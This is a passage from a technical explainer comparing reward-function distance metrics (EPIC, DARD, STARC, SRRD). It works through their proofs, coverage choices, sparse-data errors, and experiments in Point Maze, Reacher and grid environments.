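The proof of completeness uses the fact that expected return is a linear function of a policy's discounted transition counts. The possible counts form a solid shape with flat sides, in 96 dimensions for the environments above, so a small ball fits inside it. If the canonical rewards of R₁ and R₂ point in different directions, we can choose two policies whose counts lie at opposite ends of a diameter of the ball and whose expected returns are equal under R₂ but different under R₁. The difference under R₁ grows with the angle between the two directions, and so with the distance.

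The two policies in this argument are usually not optimal, and completeness doesn't imply that a fully trained agent loses anything. Suppose a learned reward agrees with the true one under the uneven dynamics, except that it gives −0.4 for y in state 1 instead of 0.5. Always taking x is optimal under both rewards, but VAL with the uniformly random policy gives a distance of 0.32. One policy takes y in state 2 and x otherwise. Another always takes x in state 2 but takes y one time in ten in state 1. Starting from state 1, their true returns are 7.58 and 7.74, while the learned reward gives 7.58 and 6.95. Choosing between them by the learned reward therefore picks the worse policy and loses 0.16 in true return. This matters if training stops early or can only reach certain policies, but not if the agent always ends up with an optimal policy.

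### Are all these metrics really equivalent?

Suppose two distances, d₁ and d₂, are both sound and complete. Completeness of d₁ and soundness of d₂ give

L₁ × range × d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ × range × d₂,

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the roles gives a bound in the other direction. Mathematicians call two such distances *bilipschitz equivalent*. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards, and that nobody should expect to improve on it much.

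The proof is correct, but its conclusion is too strong for practical purposes because the constants depend on the environment and can be large. For example, the ball in the completeness argument may be tiny, which makes L tiny too. Within those constants, two equivalent distances can rank a pair of learned rewards in opposite orders. For the learned reward with −0.4 in state 1, three valid STARC metrics give different distances: 0.32 for VAL with the uniformly random policy, 0.27 for VAL with the policy that always takes x, and 0.35 for the minimal canonicalization.

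Skalse and Abate work out which changes to a reward keep it within a distance ε of the original, using half the L2 distance and the minimal canonicalization. If ε is below 0.5, changes other than shaping, redistribution and scaling can be at most 2ε√(1 − ε²) times the length of the canonical reward. A distance of 0.1 therefore allows such a change of about 20% of that length.

Canonical rewards at right angles have a distance of 0.71 on this scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all pairs of rewards near 0.5, and Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but half an L2 distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of only 60 degrees. (If one instead divides the angle by 180 degrees, right angles do come out at 0.5.)

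*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy measure to stop tracking the true goal when people optimize the proxy hard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this with the angle between projected rewards, which is a STARC metric. If the angle is below 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy almost always raises the true return at first, but further optimization can lower it.

### The criticism of EPIC's regret bound

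Gleave and colleagues' bound on regret is proportional to the EPIC distance times ‖R‖, the size of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues extend a bound of this form from optimal policies to every pair of policies, with a constant that is the same for all dynamics. They object to scaling the bound by ‖R‖, because regret should be judged against the range of returns that policies can achieve. A regret of 5 is minor if that range is 1,000, but it is the largest possible if the range is 5. Shaping and redistribution can make ‖R‖ arbitrarily large without changing the range.

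They use this to prove that EPIC is unsound under all dynamics. The proof shrinks a reward and its negative, then adds the same large redistribution term to each. The term doesn't change any policy's return, so the two rewards still order the policies in opposite ways. But it makes up nearly all of both rewards, so the EPIC distance between them is close to zero.

In the two-state example under the even dynamics, suppose both reward functions give x a reward of M on arriving in state 1 and −M on arriving in state 2, which averages to zero. One reward function gives 0.5 for y and the other gives −0.5. The best action is then y under the first and x under the second, so choosing by the second loses 5, the entire range of the first. With uniform coverage, their EPIC distance is 1/√(8M² + 1), which is 0.33 for M = 1, 0.035 for M = 10 and 0.0035 for M = 100. The EPIC bound still holds because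 ‖R‖ grows as fast as the distance shrinks, but it doesn't show that the entire range is at stake.

In EPIC's defence, it was built to be independent of the dynamics, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Under the uneven dynamics, x averages 0.8M, so if M is at least 1, x is the better action under both rewards and they order all policies identically. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1 under the even dynamics and 0 under the uneven ones, so a distance that ignores the dynamics can't be correct for both. For M = 10, the rewards rank the actions differently only if x leads to state 1 with a probability between 0.475 and 0.525, so EPIC's low value is a fair summary of how they compare across different dynamics. But it would mislead someone who knows that the agent will face the even dynamics.

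EPIC's lack of completeness is harder to justify this way. The two earlier rewards, which swap the values 1 and 0.5 between two next states, order all policies identically under any dynamics. But they differ by more than shaping and scaling, so any distance that ignores only those two changes must be nonzero between them.

A better distance across all dynamics would have to ignore such differences too. Nobody has built one, because nobody has worked out exactly which rewards agree under all dynamics, a question Skalse and Abate leave open.

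### How well does it track regret?

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics on 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95.

1. Draw random dynamics in which each action can lead to only a few states (about 5 of the 32 on average).
2. Draw 16 pairs of random transition rewards, some of them sparse, rescaled, shifted or shaped.
3. For each pair, move from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps, and compare the first reward with the one reached at each step. Without the intermediate rewards, nearly every pair would have been unrelated.
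4. Find the best policy for each of the two rewards and compute how much each reward loses under the other's policy, as a share of its range. The regret is the average of the two shares.

This gave 49,152 comparisons. The table shows the correlation between distance and regret for different canonicalizations. "Weighted" means each transition counts in proportion to its probability, so impossible transitions don't count. "VAL without averaging" is R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s'), which removes shaping but not redistribution. VAL used the uniformly random policy.

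| Canonicalization | L2 norm | Weighted L2 norm | Best combination of norms tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

In the first column, STARC has a clearly higher correlation than EPIC and DARD. Replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm, which sums absolute values, raises STARC's correlation to 0.873.

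Much of its lead comes from impossible transitions, though. With the weighted L2 norm, the gap between STARC and EPIC shrinks from 0.078 to 0.033. The highest correlation in the whole experiment, 0.876, belongs to a distance that doesn't remove redistribution at all. STARC's real advantage is that it is less sensitive to how one weights the transitions. Weighting makes no difference in its row, because VAL gives every next state the same value, while a poor combination of norms brings EPIC's correlation down to 0.052. (Weighting also makes EPIC depend on the dynamics, so the weighted version is no longer the distance that Gleave and colleagues designed.)

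The choice of norms also matters for STARC. Its correlation ranges from 0.707 to 0.873 across the combinations that include normalization, although these are all equivalent up to constants.

The experiment provides limited evidence about transfer for two reasons. First, every comparison used the same dynamics for the distance and the regret, so a reward that matches the true one only under those dynamics, like the learned R(s,a) in the two-state example, would score perfectly. Second, the rewards were random mixtures, which vary smoothly from identical to unrelated. On robotics tasks with automatically designed rewards, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score.

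### Estimating it in a large environment

VAL needs a value function, which one can compute exactly in a small environment. In a large environment, Skalse and colleagues train a neural network to predict the returns of a fixed policy, and estimate the remaining averages from sampled transitions.

They tried this in the Reacher robot-arm simulator, where the true reward is the negative distance to the target minus a penalty for large actions. They didn't halve the L2 distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

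| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0.90 | 0 |
| Version with a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their values are far off. An estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent rewards corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the negative reward is too small. Independent errors in the two value functions would explain why one estimate is too large and the other too small, since noise moves any correlation towards zero and so every distance towards 1.41.

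EPIC avoids this problem because its sampled averages cancel shaping exactly if both rewards use the same samples. VAL cancels shaping only as well as the network has learned that shaping lowers V by Φ(s) in each state, and here the potential Φ was a random function of all 11 state variables. Estimating both value functions from the same long rollouts should help, because the shaping terms cancel along each rollout except for the potentials at its two ends.

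The appendix also defines a reward that equals the true one on possible transitions and is random on all others. This reward would have tested the feature that sets STARC apart from EPIC, but the results table doesn't include it.

Nyanhongo and colleagues consider the computation needed for value functions a significant limitation of STARC, and describe its gain in correlation over EPIC and DARD as marginal. They restrict their own work to distances that need only samples. Finding these value functions takes less computation than training a policy on each reward, because the policy that V describes never changes, but each reward function needs its own value function.

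### Which dynamics to use

Skalse and colleagues don't regard the dependence on the dynamics as a meaningful limitation. They say one can use a new environment's dynamics to evaluate a learned reward there. One doesn't have to know the transition probabilities, since VAL only needs sampled transitions.

This is the right answer when those samples are available. It would have revealed the failure of the learned R(s,a), whose distance is 0 under the training dynamics and 1 under the new ones. The value function has to come from the new environment too. Skalse and colleagues remark that V could come from a different environment, chosen to make it easy to compute, but then shaping would still cancel and redistribution would not. For example, if we compare the true reward with its redistributed version under the uneven dynamics but compute V under the even ones, the formula gives 0.88 when the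 distance should be 0.

It is harder to compare rewards that will be used under dynamics nobody can sample yet, because a low STARC distance under the training dynamics gives no assurance of a low distance under the new ones. Skalse and Abate prove this for inverse reinforcement learning with any data source that redistribution doesn't affect, such as a demonstrator's policy. If the dynamics change even slightly in a single state, the rewards that fit the data include two at a distance of 1 under the new dynamics. The same holds if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state.

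A related result is that if the learner assumes dynamics even slightly different from those that produced the demonstrations, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, whichever dynamics are used to measure the error.

These results rely on rewards that can be arbitrarily large compared with the differences that matter. In the two-state example, the training data can't distinguish rewards of 50 and −50 for x's two outcomes from rewards of −50 and 50, since both average zero. If the probability that x leads to state 1 then rises from 0.5 to 0.51, they average 1 and −1, on either side of the 0.5 for y, so the two reward functions are at distance 1. But if we know that every reward lies between −1 and 1, x's average can move by at most 0.02, and y is still better. Skalse and Abate discuss a different restriction: allowing only rewards of the form R(s,a). This leaves nothing to redistribute, but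 it only helps if the true reward has that form.

If there are no samples from the new environment but there are a few plausible sets of dynamics, one can compute STARC under each and look at the largest distance. Otherwise, EPIC is the safer choice because its bound holds for all dynamics, though it may be loose.

Reporting the range of the true reward next to any STARC distance is also useful, because normalization hides how much return an agent can lose. Let p be the probability that x leads to state 1. The true average for x is 2p − 1, which exceeds the 0.5 for y once p is above 0.75. The STARC distance between the true reward and the learned R(s,a) then jumps from 0 to 1. At p = 0.76, always taking x returns 5.2 and always taking y returns 5.0, so the agent that trains on the learned reward loses the entire range of 0.2. This is the worst possible outcome by the standard of Skalse and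 colleagues, but someone who measures the true reward in money might not care about losing 0.2.

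## Choosing the transitions to measure on

The distance between two reward functions also depends on which transitions are used to calculate it. EPIC first canonicalizes each reward function, removing shaping with averages over a distribution of states and a distribution of actions. It then computes the correlation between the canonicalized rewards, weighting each transition by its probability under the coverage distribution.

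Gleave and colleagues allow the coverage transitions to be chosen separately from the state and action distributions. In most of their experiments, though, they take those distributions from the coverage transitions, so changing the coverage changes the distributions too. In the two-state example, we can change one without changing the other.

### The same rewards on different transitions

The earlier EPIC calculations gave all eight transitions equal weight. Suppose we instead record the transitions of an agent that acts at random under the uneven dynamics, where x leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. We keep the uniform distributions inside the canonicalization, so the canonical rewards stay the same and only their weights change.

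| Transition | Equal weights | Weights under the uneven dynamics | Canonical true reward | Canonical learned R(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, arriving in 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| x, arriving in 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| y, arriving in either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal weights the correlation was 1/3 and the EPIC distance 0.577. With the new weights, the canonical true reward averages 0.4 and the learned one 0. The average product of the two is

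0.45 × 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.05 × (−1.25) × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0375.

The standard deviations are 0.45 and 0.25, so the correlation is −0.0375/(0.45 × 0.25) = −1/3, and the distance rises to √(2/3) ≈ 0.816.

The sign flips because the learned reward depends only on the action and is higher for y. The correlation is therefore positive when y has the higher average true reward on the sampled transitions and negative when x does. With equal weights, the averages are 0 for x and 0.5 for y. Under the uneven dynamics, they are 0.8 and 0.5. If x leads to state 1 with probability 0.75, the two actions are equally good, the correlation is 0 and the EPIC distance is 0.71. The STARC distance jumps from 0 to 1 at that probability, whereas the EPIC distance changes smoothly.

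So the EPIC distance depends on the dynamics if the coverage transitions come from a real environment, even though the canonicalization doesn't use them. This is useful when the agent will be deployed in that environment, since a distance of 0.816 is a better warning of a regret of 3 than a distance of 0.577.

Using transitions from the environment's dynamics doesn't make EPIC equivalent to STARC, however. The redistributed reward from the first table orders all policies exactly as the true reward does under the uneven dynamics, but using transitions from those dynamics lowers its EPIC distance from the true reward only from 0.98 to 0.89.

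### What breaks when the distributions differ

Skalse and colleagues define EPIC with the same distributions for canonicalizing rewards and for comparing them, so the final comparison also draws s, a and s' independently. They point out that using different distributions breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results, because the canonical reward may no longer average zero. In the example, its average rises from 0 to 0.4.

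EPIC's original regret bound relies on the zero average, as noted earlier. So does the result that EPIC equals half the L2 distance between the normalized canonical rewards. With the new weights, half the L2 distance is 0.79, while the Pearson distance is 0.82. The two are equal again if we subtract each canonical reward's average over the coverage distribution before normalizing, as Skalse and colleagues suggest.

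EPIC's other basic properties survive. Shaping still cancels whatever the coverage distribution is, and the distance still obeys the triangle inequality.

The canonicalization has a condition of its own, which is that S and S' must have the same distribution. If they don't, as Nyanhongo and colleagues spell out, shaping a reward with a potential Φ changes its canonical form by

γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')].

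Suppose we draw S uniformly but draw S' from the next states recorded under the uneven dynamics, 30% of which are state 2. With Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10, the leftover is 0.9 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8.

This leftover is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation, but it would distort a distance that normalizes the canonical rewards without first subtracting their averages. Missing data can produce a leftover that varies between transitions, which distorts the correlation too.

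The distributions inside the canonicalization also determine how much an error in one reward can affect the distance. As we saw, an error of λ changes EPIC's correction terms by at most λ(1 + γp)qr, which is 0.36λ in the two-state example with uniform distributions. If we instead take the distributions from an agent that always chooses x under the uneven dynamics, the agent spends 90% of its time in state 1, and an error on the transition from 1 to 1 by x changes the correction terms by up to 1.63λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions. But if a state has zero probability both in these distributions and in the transitions we measure on, its reward has no effect on the distance.

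### Seven kinds of coverage in Point Maze

Gleave and colleagues tested how much coverage matters in Point Maze, the task with a wall between the agent and the goal. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards: a regression model, a preference model and two from adversarial IRL, one depending on the state and the other on the state and action. They also included a fifth reward, "Mirage", which they designed to give misleading distances.

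They took coverage transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They also tried four deliberately bad choices:

- "Shuffled" draws the states, actions and next states of the random policy independently of each other.
- "Noise" draws states and next states from a normal distribution, and actions uniformly.
- "Jail" confines the random policy to a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away.
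- "Far corner" uses a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preference | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| Adversarial IRL, R(s) | 572 | 520 | 404 | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
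| Adversarial IRL, R(s,a) | 776 | 930 | 894 | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the learned rewards, the three sensible choices give the same ranking, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. The baselines are much less stable. Under NPEC, the state-only reward is 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference model is with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. The same ratio falls from 22 to 1.5 for ERC and from about 8 to 5 for EPIC.

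Shuffled coverage is close to what the original proof of the regret bound requires, because it draws the parts of each transition independently. But most of these transitions involve jumps that the agent can't make, and the regression model's distance is more than three times as large as under random coverage. Shuffled coverage is therefore a worse way to evaluate a model trained on real transitions. Noise increases the distances further, to about 400 for the two best models, but doesn't change the ranking.

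Under Jail, the regression model's distance is 705, almost the same as the 707 of an unrelated reward, and the preference model looks the best of the four. This is probably because the true reward varies so little inside such a small square that even small errors in the model outweigh it. Short timesteps cause the same problem for DARD. Under Far corner, the two adversarial IRL rewards swap order. Gleave and colleagues' results therefore show EPIC's ranking changing under both Jail and Far corner, although they write that it changes under only one of the four bad distributions.

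### Mirage

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. An agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

Under random coverage, Mirage's distance is 17.0, half the regression model's, so someone choosing by EPIC distance would pick it over every learned reward. The random policy rarely gets near the mirage state. The expert is even less likely to go there, and its transitions give a distance of 0.05, the same as EPIC's estimate for the true reward compared with itself. Under the mixture, the distance is 397. The expert steps take the agent round the wall, and the random steps lead it away from the goal and towards the mirage.

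The regret bound still holds here, but it is so loose that a distance of 0.05 guarantees nothing about regret. Its constant K grows as the coverage of what optimal policies do gets thinner, and the optimal policy for Mirage goes to a place that the expert almost never visits.

Under random coverage, the spread of the estimates was a warning sign, though their average was not. Gleave and colleagues repeated each estimate with 30 random seeds. The 95% interval was 3.49 to 35.2 for Mirage, but only 35.5 to 36.1 for the regression model. Mirage's wide interval suggests that a few rare transitions account for most of its distance. Expert coverage produces no such warning sign, because none of its samples come near enough to the mirage.

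Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward function as a black box, including training a policy on it, is informative only about the transitions it visits. They advise covering plausible transitions broadly. The mixture does this, but it also worked partly by luck, because the mirage happened to be where a straying expert could reach it. A policy trained on the learned reward itself is the most certain to find a mirage. Adding its transitions to the coverage requires a training run, which reward distances are supposed to avoid, but one run may be worth it before anyone deploys the reward.

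### When some rewards are missing

So far we have assumed that we can look up the reward of any triple. We can do this if the reward function is a program or a neural network, although the output is sometimes meaningless, but not if all we have is a record of past transitions and their rewards.

Nyanhongo and colleagues call this problem transition sparsity. It arises from too little data and from impossible moves. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 triples, but if every move goes where the agent intends, at most 400 of them can appear in the data.

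EPIC's sample estimate works poorly when some transitions are unseen. It averages the rewards for leaving a state over N_M sampled actions and next states. Nyanhongo and colleagues leave unseen transitions out of the sum but still divide by N_M, which amounts to treating every missing reward as zero.

They show the effect in an example with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. The true reward is 1 for every transition, and they add shaping with random potentials between −20 and 20. The canonical form of a constant reward is 0, so the shaped reward should also canonicalize to 0. They canonicalize the reward for going from state 1 to state 2 in 1,000 simulations, each with new potentials.

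| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 33% | 2.84 |
| 77% | 7.36 |

The average stays near 0, but any single comparison can be far off. Suppose the data include only two of the eight transitions out of state 1. Shaping lowers each of their rewards by Φ(1), so their sum falls by 2Φ(1). The average is this sum divided by 8, so it falls by only Φ(1)/4. Subtracting it therefore removes a quarter of the shaping. The remaining three quarters can be as large as 15 when the true reward is 1, and it depends on which state the agent is leaving, so it affects the correlation.

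### SRRD: averaging over recorded successors

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) to reduce these errors. SRRD replaces EPIC's averages over all states with averages over states that follow one another in the data.

Let S₁ be the recorded successors of s', and S₂ those of s. Let S₃ contain the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ their next states. A first attempt at a canonical form is

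R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄)].

This uses successors as DARD does, and its last term covers the whole sample, as EPIC's does. But if we shape R with Φ and write Φ₁ for the average of Φ over S₁, and so on, the result changes by

γ²Φ₁ − γΦ₂ + γΦ₃ − γ²Φ₄.

The last two terms are the same for every transition, but Φ₁ and Φ₂ vary. Shaping lowers the reward for leaving a state by that state's potential, so we can cancel each of the four terms by adding a reward for leaving the corresponding set. The added rewards introduce new potentials for the states where those transitions end. These new potentials cancel in pairs if the added transitions from S₁ and S₄ end in the same set of states, and those from S₂ and S₃ end in another. SRRD uses S₅, the successors of S₁, for the first pair and S₆, the successors of S₂, for the second.

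| Term in SRRD's canonical form | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s',A,S₁) | γ²Φ₁ − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s,A,S₂) | −γΦ₂ + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S₃,A,S₄) | −γ²Φ₄ + γΦ₃ |
| γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) | γ³Φ₅ − γ²Φ₁ |
| −γR(S₂,A,S₆) | −γ²Φ₆ + γΦ₂ |
| γR(S₃,A,S₆) | γ²Φ₆ − γΦ₃ |
| −γ²R(S₄,A,S₅) | −γ³Φ₅ + γ²Φ₄ |

Everything in the right-hand column cancels, provided that no rewards are missing. The distance is then the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards.

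In the first six rows, the agent goes from a state to a successor, so the data are likely to contain many of these transitions. The last two rows are riskier, because S₆ contains successors of S₂, not of S₃, and S₅ contains successors of S₁, not of S₄. But S₁ is a subset of S₄, so the last row includes all the transitions from S₁ to S₅, and the data contain some of these. Likewise, S₂ is a subset of S₃ once terminal states, where a run ends, are removed from S₂.

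If every state can follow every other and the data are complete, all these sets are the same, and SRRD, DARD and EPIC have the same canonical form. For N_V transitions and N_M sampled state-action pairs, SRRD and DARD need on the order of N_V × N_M² reward lookups, while EPIC needs on the order of N_V × N_M.

### What do SRRD's error bounds show?

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound on the shaping that each method leaves behind. They divide the part of the leftover that varies between transitions by the largest value the unshaped canonical reward could have. Let M be the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute unshaped reward. The relative error is then at most

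- M/Z for EPIC,
- 2M/(3Z) for DARD,
- M/(3Z) for SRRD.

The theorem assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that their samples contain the same transitions, and that hardly any transitions from states to their successors are missing.

The ranking of these bounds is weaker evidence for SRRD than it looks. The proof bounds the worst-case leftover shaping by 2M for all three methods. The bounds differ only in the divisor, which is Z times the number of terms that remain in the formula when the unreliable ones are missing. EPIC has two such terms, DARD three and SRRD six. A method could therefore improve its bound by adding terms, without removing any more shaping.

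The last step of the proof sets γ to 1, which hides SRRD's advantage. Without that step, the worst-case leftovers are (1 + γ)M for EPIC, γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. For γ = 0.7, the value in the experiments on sparse data, these are 1.7M, 1.19M and 0.83M. For γ = 0.99, they are nearly equal. SRRD's leftover is also made up of averages over sets of states, which usually vary less than the potentials of single states.

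The assumption about successors is also hard to satisfy. SRRD's sample estimate pairs every state in S₂ with every state in S₆. Suppose an agent can move in four directions on a large grid. A square in the middle has four neighbours, and from them the agent can reach nine squares. Only 16 of these 36 pairs are possible moves, so more than half are missing however much data we collect. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the methods may not rank in the order the theorem predicts.

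The SRRD paper also gives a regret bound of 32K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the SRRD distance. This is EPIC's bound with a constant twice as large, because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. But the proof needs the canonical reward to average to zero, and it shows this only when all the sets of next states coincide. In that case SRRD is the same as EPIC, so the proof doesn't cover the sparse data SRRD is designed for.

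### Tests on sparse data

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the distances on a 20 × 20 grid and on a simplified 20 × 20 version of Bouncing Balls. In each trial, they generated a reward and a shaped copy, so the correct distance was always 0. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. They sampled transitions for each by running a random policy between 1 and 2,000 times, and measured the distance on the transitions that both samples contained. They averaged 200 trials for each setting and included the plain Pearson distance as a baseline.

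When one step in ten was a jump to a random state, more runs gradually filled in the missing transitions. The SRRD distance approached 0 at the lowest coverage, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, more runs didn't help much, because at most 1,600 of the 640,000 triples were possible. SRRD again did best, while EPIC was hardly better than the plain Pearson distance.

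Every pair of rewards in this test was equivalent, so a distance that always returned 0 would have scored perfectly. The results therefore show that SRRD makes fewer false distinctions, but not that it detects real ones.

Some variations tested whether the result depends on the details:

- Dividing only by the number of transitions seen, instead of by N_M, generally made all three distances more accurate. SRRD kept its lead, especially when the data contained no more than 20% of the triples.
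- Filling in the missing rewards by linear regression helped when the reward was a polynomial in the agent's position and other features. It made things worse for random rewards and for ones built from sine functions.
- Adding random noise as large as the largest reward narrowed SRRD's lead. With noise five times as large, all the distances did about as badly as the plain Pearson distance.

The regression result also applies to reward models. A neural network trained on real transitions fills in the rewards of impossible ones in much the same way, and how well it does this depends on how simple the true reward is.

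SRRD did less well in a smaller test on a 15 × 15 grid. The test compared two shaped samples of the same reward, which was learned by adversarial IRL and defined only for possible moves. The correct distance is 0, because the samples differ only by shaping. Depending on the policy that collected the data, SRRD gave distances between 0.56 and 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70. Nyanhongo and colleagues treat 0.58, the SRRD distance when the data contain every possible move, as the benchmark. A distance of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 1/3, which is what EPIC gave with equal weights for the faulty R(s,a) in the two-state example.

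### Telling agents apart by their rewards

In a second experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether the distances can also detect real differences. They took sets of trajectories from several agents and computed a reward function for each set. They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the most common label among the items closest to it, to identify the agent behind each reward. They did this in seven domains, including StarCraft II, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, robot manipulation and hospital records. In each domain they used hand-written rewards and three kinds of inverse reinforcement learning, which made 28 comparisons.

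The table gives the percentage of rewards classified correctly, averaged over the seven domains.

| Source of the rewards | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 63.9 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Adversarial IRL | 71.3 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Preferential-trajectory IRL | 69.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 comparisons. DARD was the most accurate in three of the others and EPIC in two, by at most 1.1 percentage points. SRRD's advantage was statistically significant over EPIC in 22 comparisons and over DARD in 24. Its largest lead was in a drone-combat simulation with preferential-trajectory IRL, where its accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 65.1% for DARD, the runner-up.

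So SRRD's low distances in the grid test don't come simply from treating all rewards as alike, but the experiment doesn't measure regret. Habits that hardly affect how well agents do the task can make two agents easy to tell apart, and two rewards that look similar can differ on the one transition that matters to task performance.

### How much can sparse data reveal?

Another method removes shaping without looking up any missing rewards. It picks the shortest of all the shaped versions of a reward, and Skalse and colleagues included it in their tests on small random environments. We can apply it to a sample by measuring length only over the recorded transitions. Finding the potential that gives the shortest version is then a least-squares problem with one unknown per state. If we compare two rewards on the same transitions, any shaping cancels exactly.

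This can also remove real differences. If the data consist of a single run that never visits a state twice, we can set Φ(s₀) = 0, choose Φ(s₁) so that shaping accounts for all of the first reward, choose Φ(s₂) to account for the second, and so on. Any two rewards therefore differ only by shaping on this run, so no formula can use these data to show that they differ in a way that matters.

More data help when runs return to the same states or reach them by different routes, because one potential then has to fit several rewards. The 20 × 20 grid with every possible move recorded has 1,600 rewards and only 400 potentials, so two reward functions can differ in many ways that no choice of potentials can remove. With only a few runs, most states may appear in just one or two transitions, and even a perfect method would have little evidence of such differences.

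### Checks to run on a measured distance

The distance is worth computing under several kinds of coverage, such as a random policy, a competent one and a mixture of the two. If the result changes a lot, we can check whether the canonicalization or the final comparison is responsible by holding the distributions inside the canonicalization fixed and varying only the one used for the comparison. We also need to repeat each estimate on several independent samples, because a wide spread in the results may be the only sign of a rare but large disagreement like Mirage's.

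Another useful number is the share of reward lookups that involve impossible transitions. In the earlier example of a move on a 3 × 3 grid, this share was 89% for EPIC's averages over moves from s and s'. In a continuous environment, a limit on how far the agent can move in one step gives a rough estimate of the share. A high share is a reason for caution mainly if one of the rewards is a neural network that takes the next state as input. For recorded data, the equivalent number is the share of lookups with no reward.

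The simplest check is to compare a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should be 0, and any other result is an error that may affect other comparisons too. This check would have caught the 0.58 from SRRD and the 0.90 from the STARC estimate in Reacher. The shaping should be about as large as we expect in the learned rewards, since the error grows with the size of the shaping. Comparing the reward with its negative, which should give the largest possible distance, checks for distances that are too small.

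EPIC always passes the shaped-copy check if it can look up every triple and uses the same samples for both rewards, so the check can't detect when the reward model's values on impossible transitions are meaningless. To detect this, we can train the reward model twice, once on the original labels and once on labels with known shaping added, and measure the distance between the two models. Both sets of labels describe the same task, so a large distance means that either the training or the lookups on unfamiliar transitions have gone wrong.

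## Checking whether a distance predicts performance under new dynamics

A reward distance is useful for transfer if a small distance, measured before the dynamics change, means that the learned reward will still train a good policy afterwards. The regret bounds guarantee this only at distances far smaller than learned rewards usually reach. STARC's high correlations with regret come from environments whose dynamics never changed, so we need an experiment that changes the dynamics.

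### What the test should look like

A proper test has five steps.

1. Learn several reward functions in one environment, then freeze them.
2. Measure each one's distance from the true reward, using only what is available before the change.
3. Change the dynamics and train a new policy from scratch on each frozen reward.
4. Add up the true reward that each policy collects. Its regret is the shortfall from the best known policy under the new dynamics.
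5. Check how well the distances predict the regrets.

The policy in step 3 has to be newly trained. An old policy may fail after the change simply because the route it learned no longer works, and the reward wouldn't have caused that failure.

The distance should also be compared with a simpler predictor, the regret of a policy trained on each reward and measured before the dynamics change. If this predicts regret after the change as well as the distance does, the distance saves computation but adds no information about transfer. The test should therefore include rewards that work before the change and fail after it, like the R(s,a) model in the two-state example, whose regret rises from 0 to 3.

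### Point Maze with the wall moved

Gleave and colleagues ran the test closest to this one for EPIC. They learned rewards in Point Maze and then moved the wall so that a policy from the original maze would run into it. They trained nine new policies on each reward in each maze. The table gives the average true return, where values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward, original maze | New policy, original maze | New policy, wall moved |
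|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, R(s) | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, R(s,a) | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
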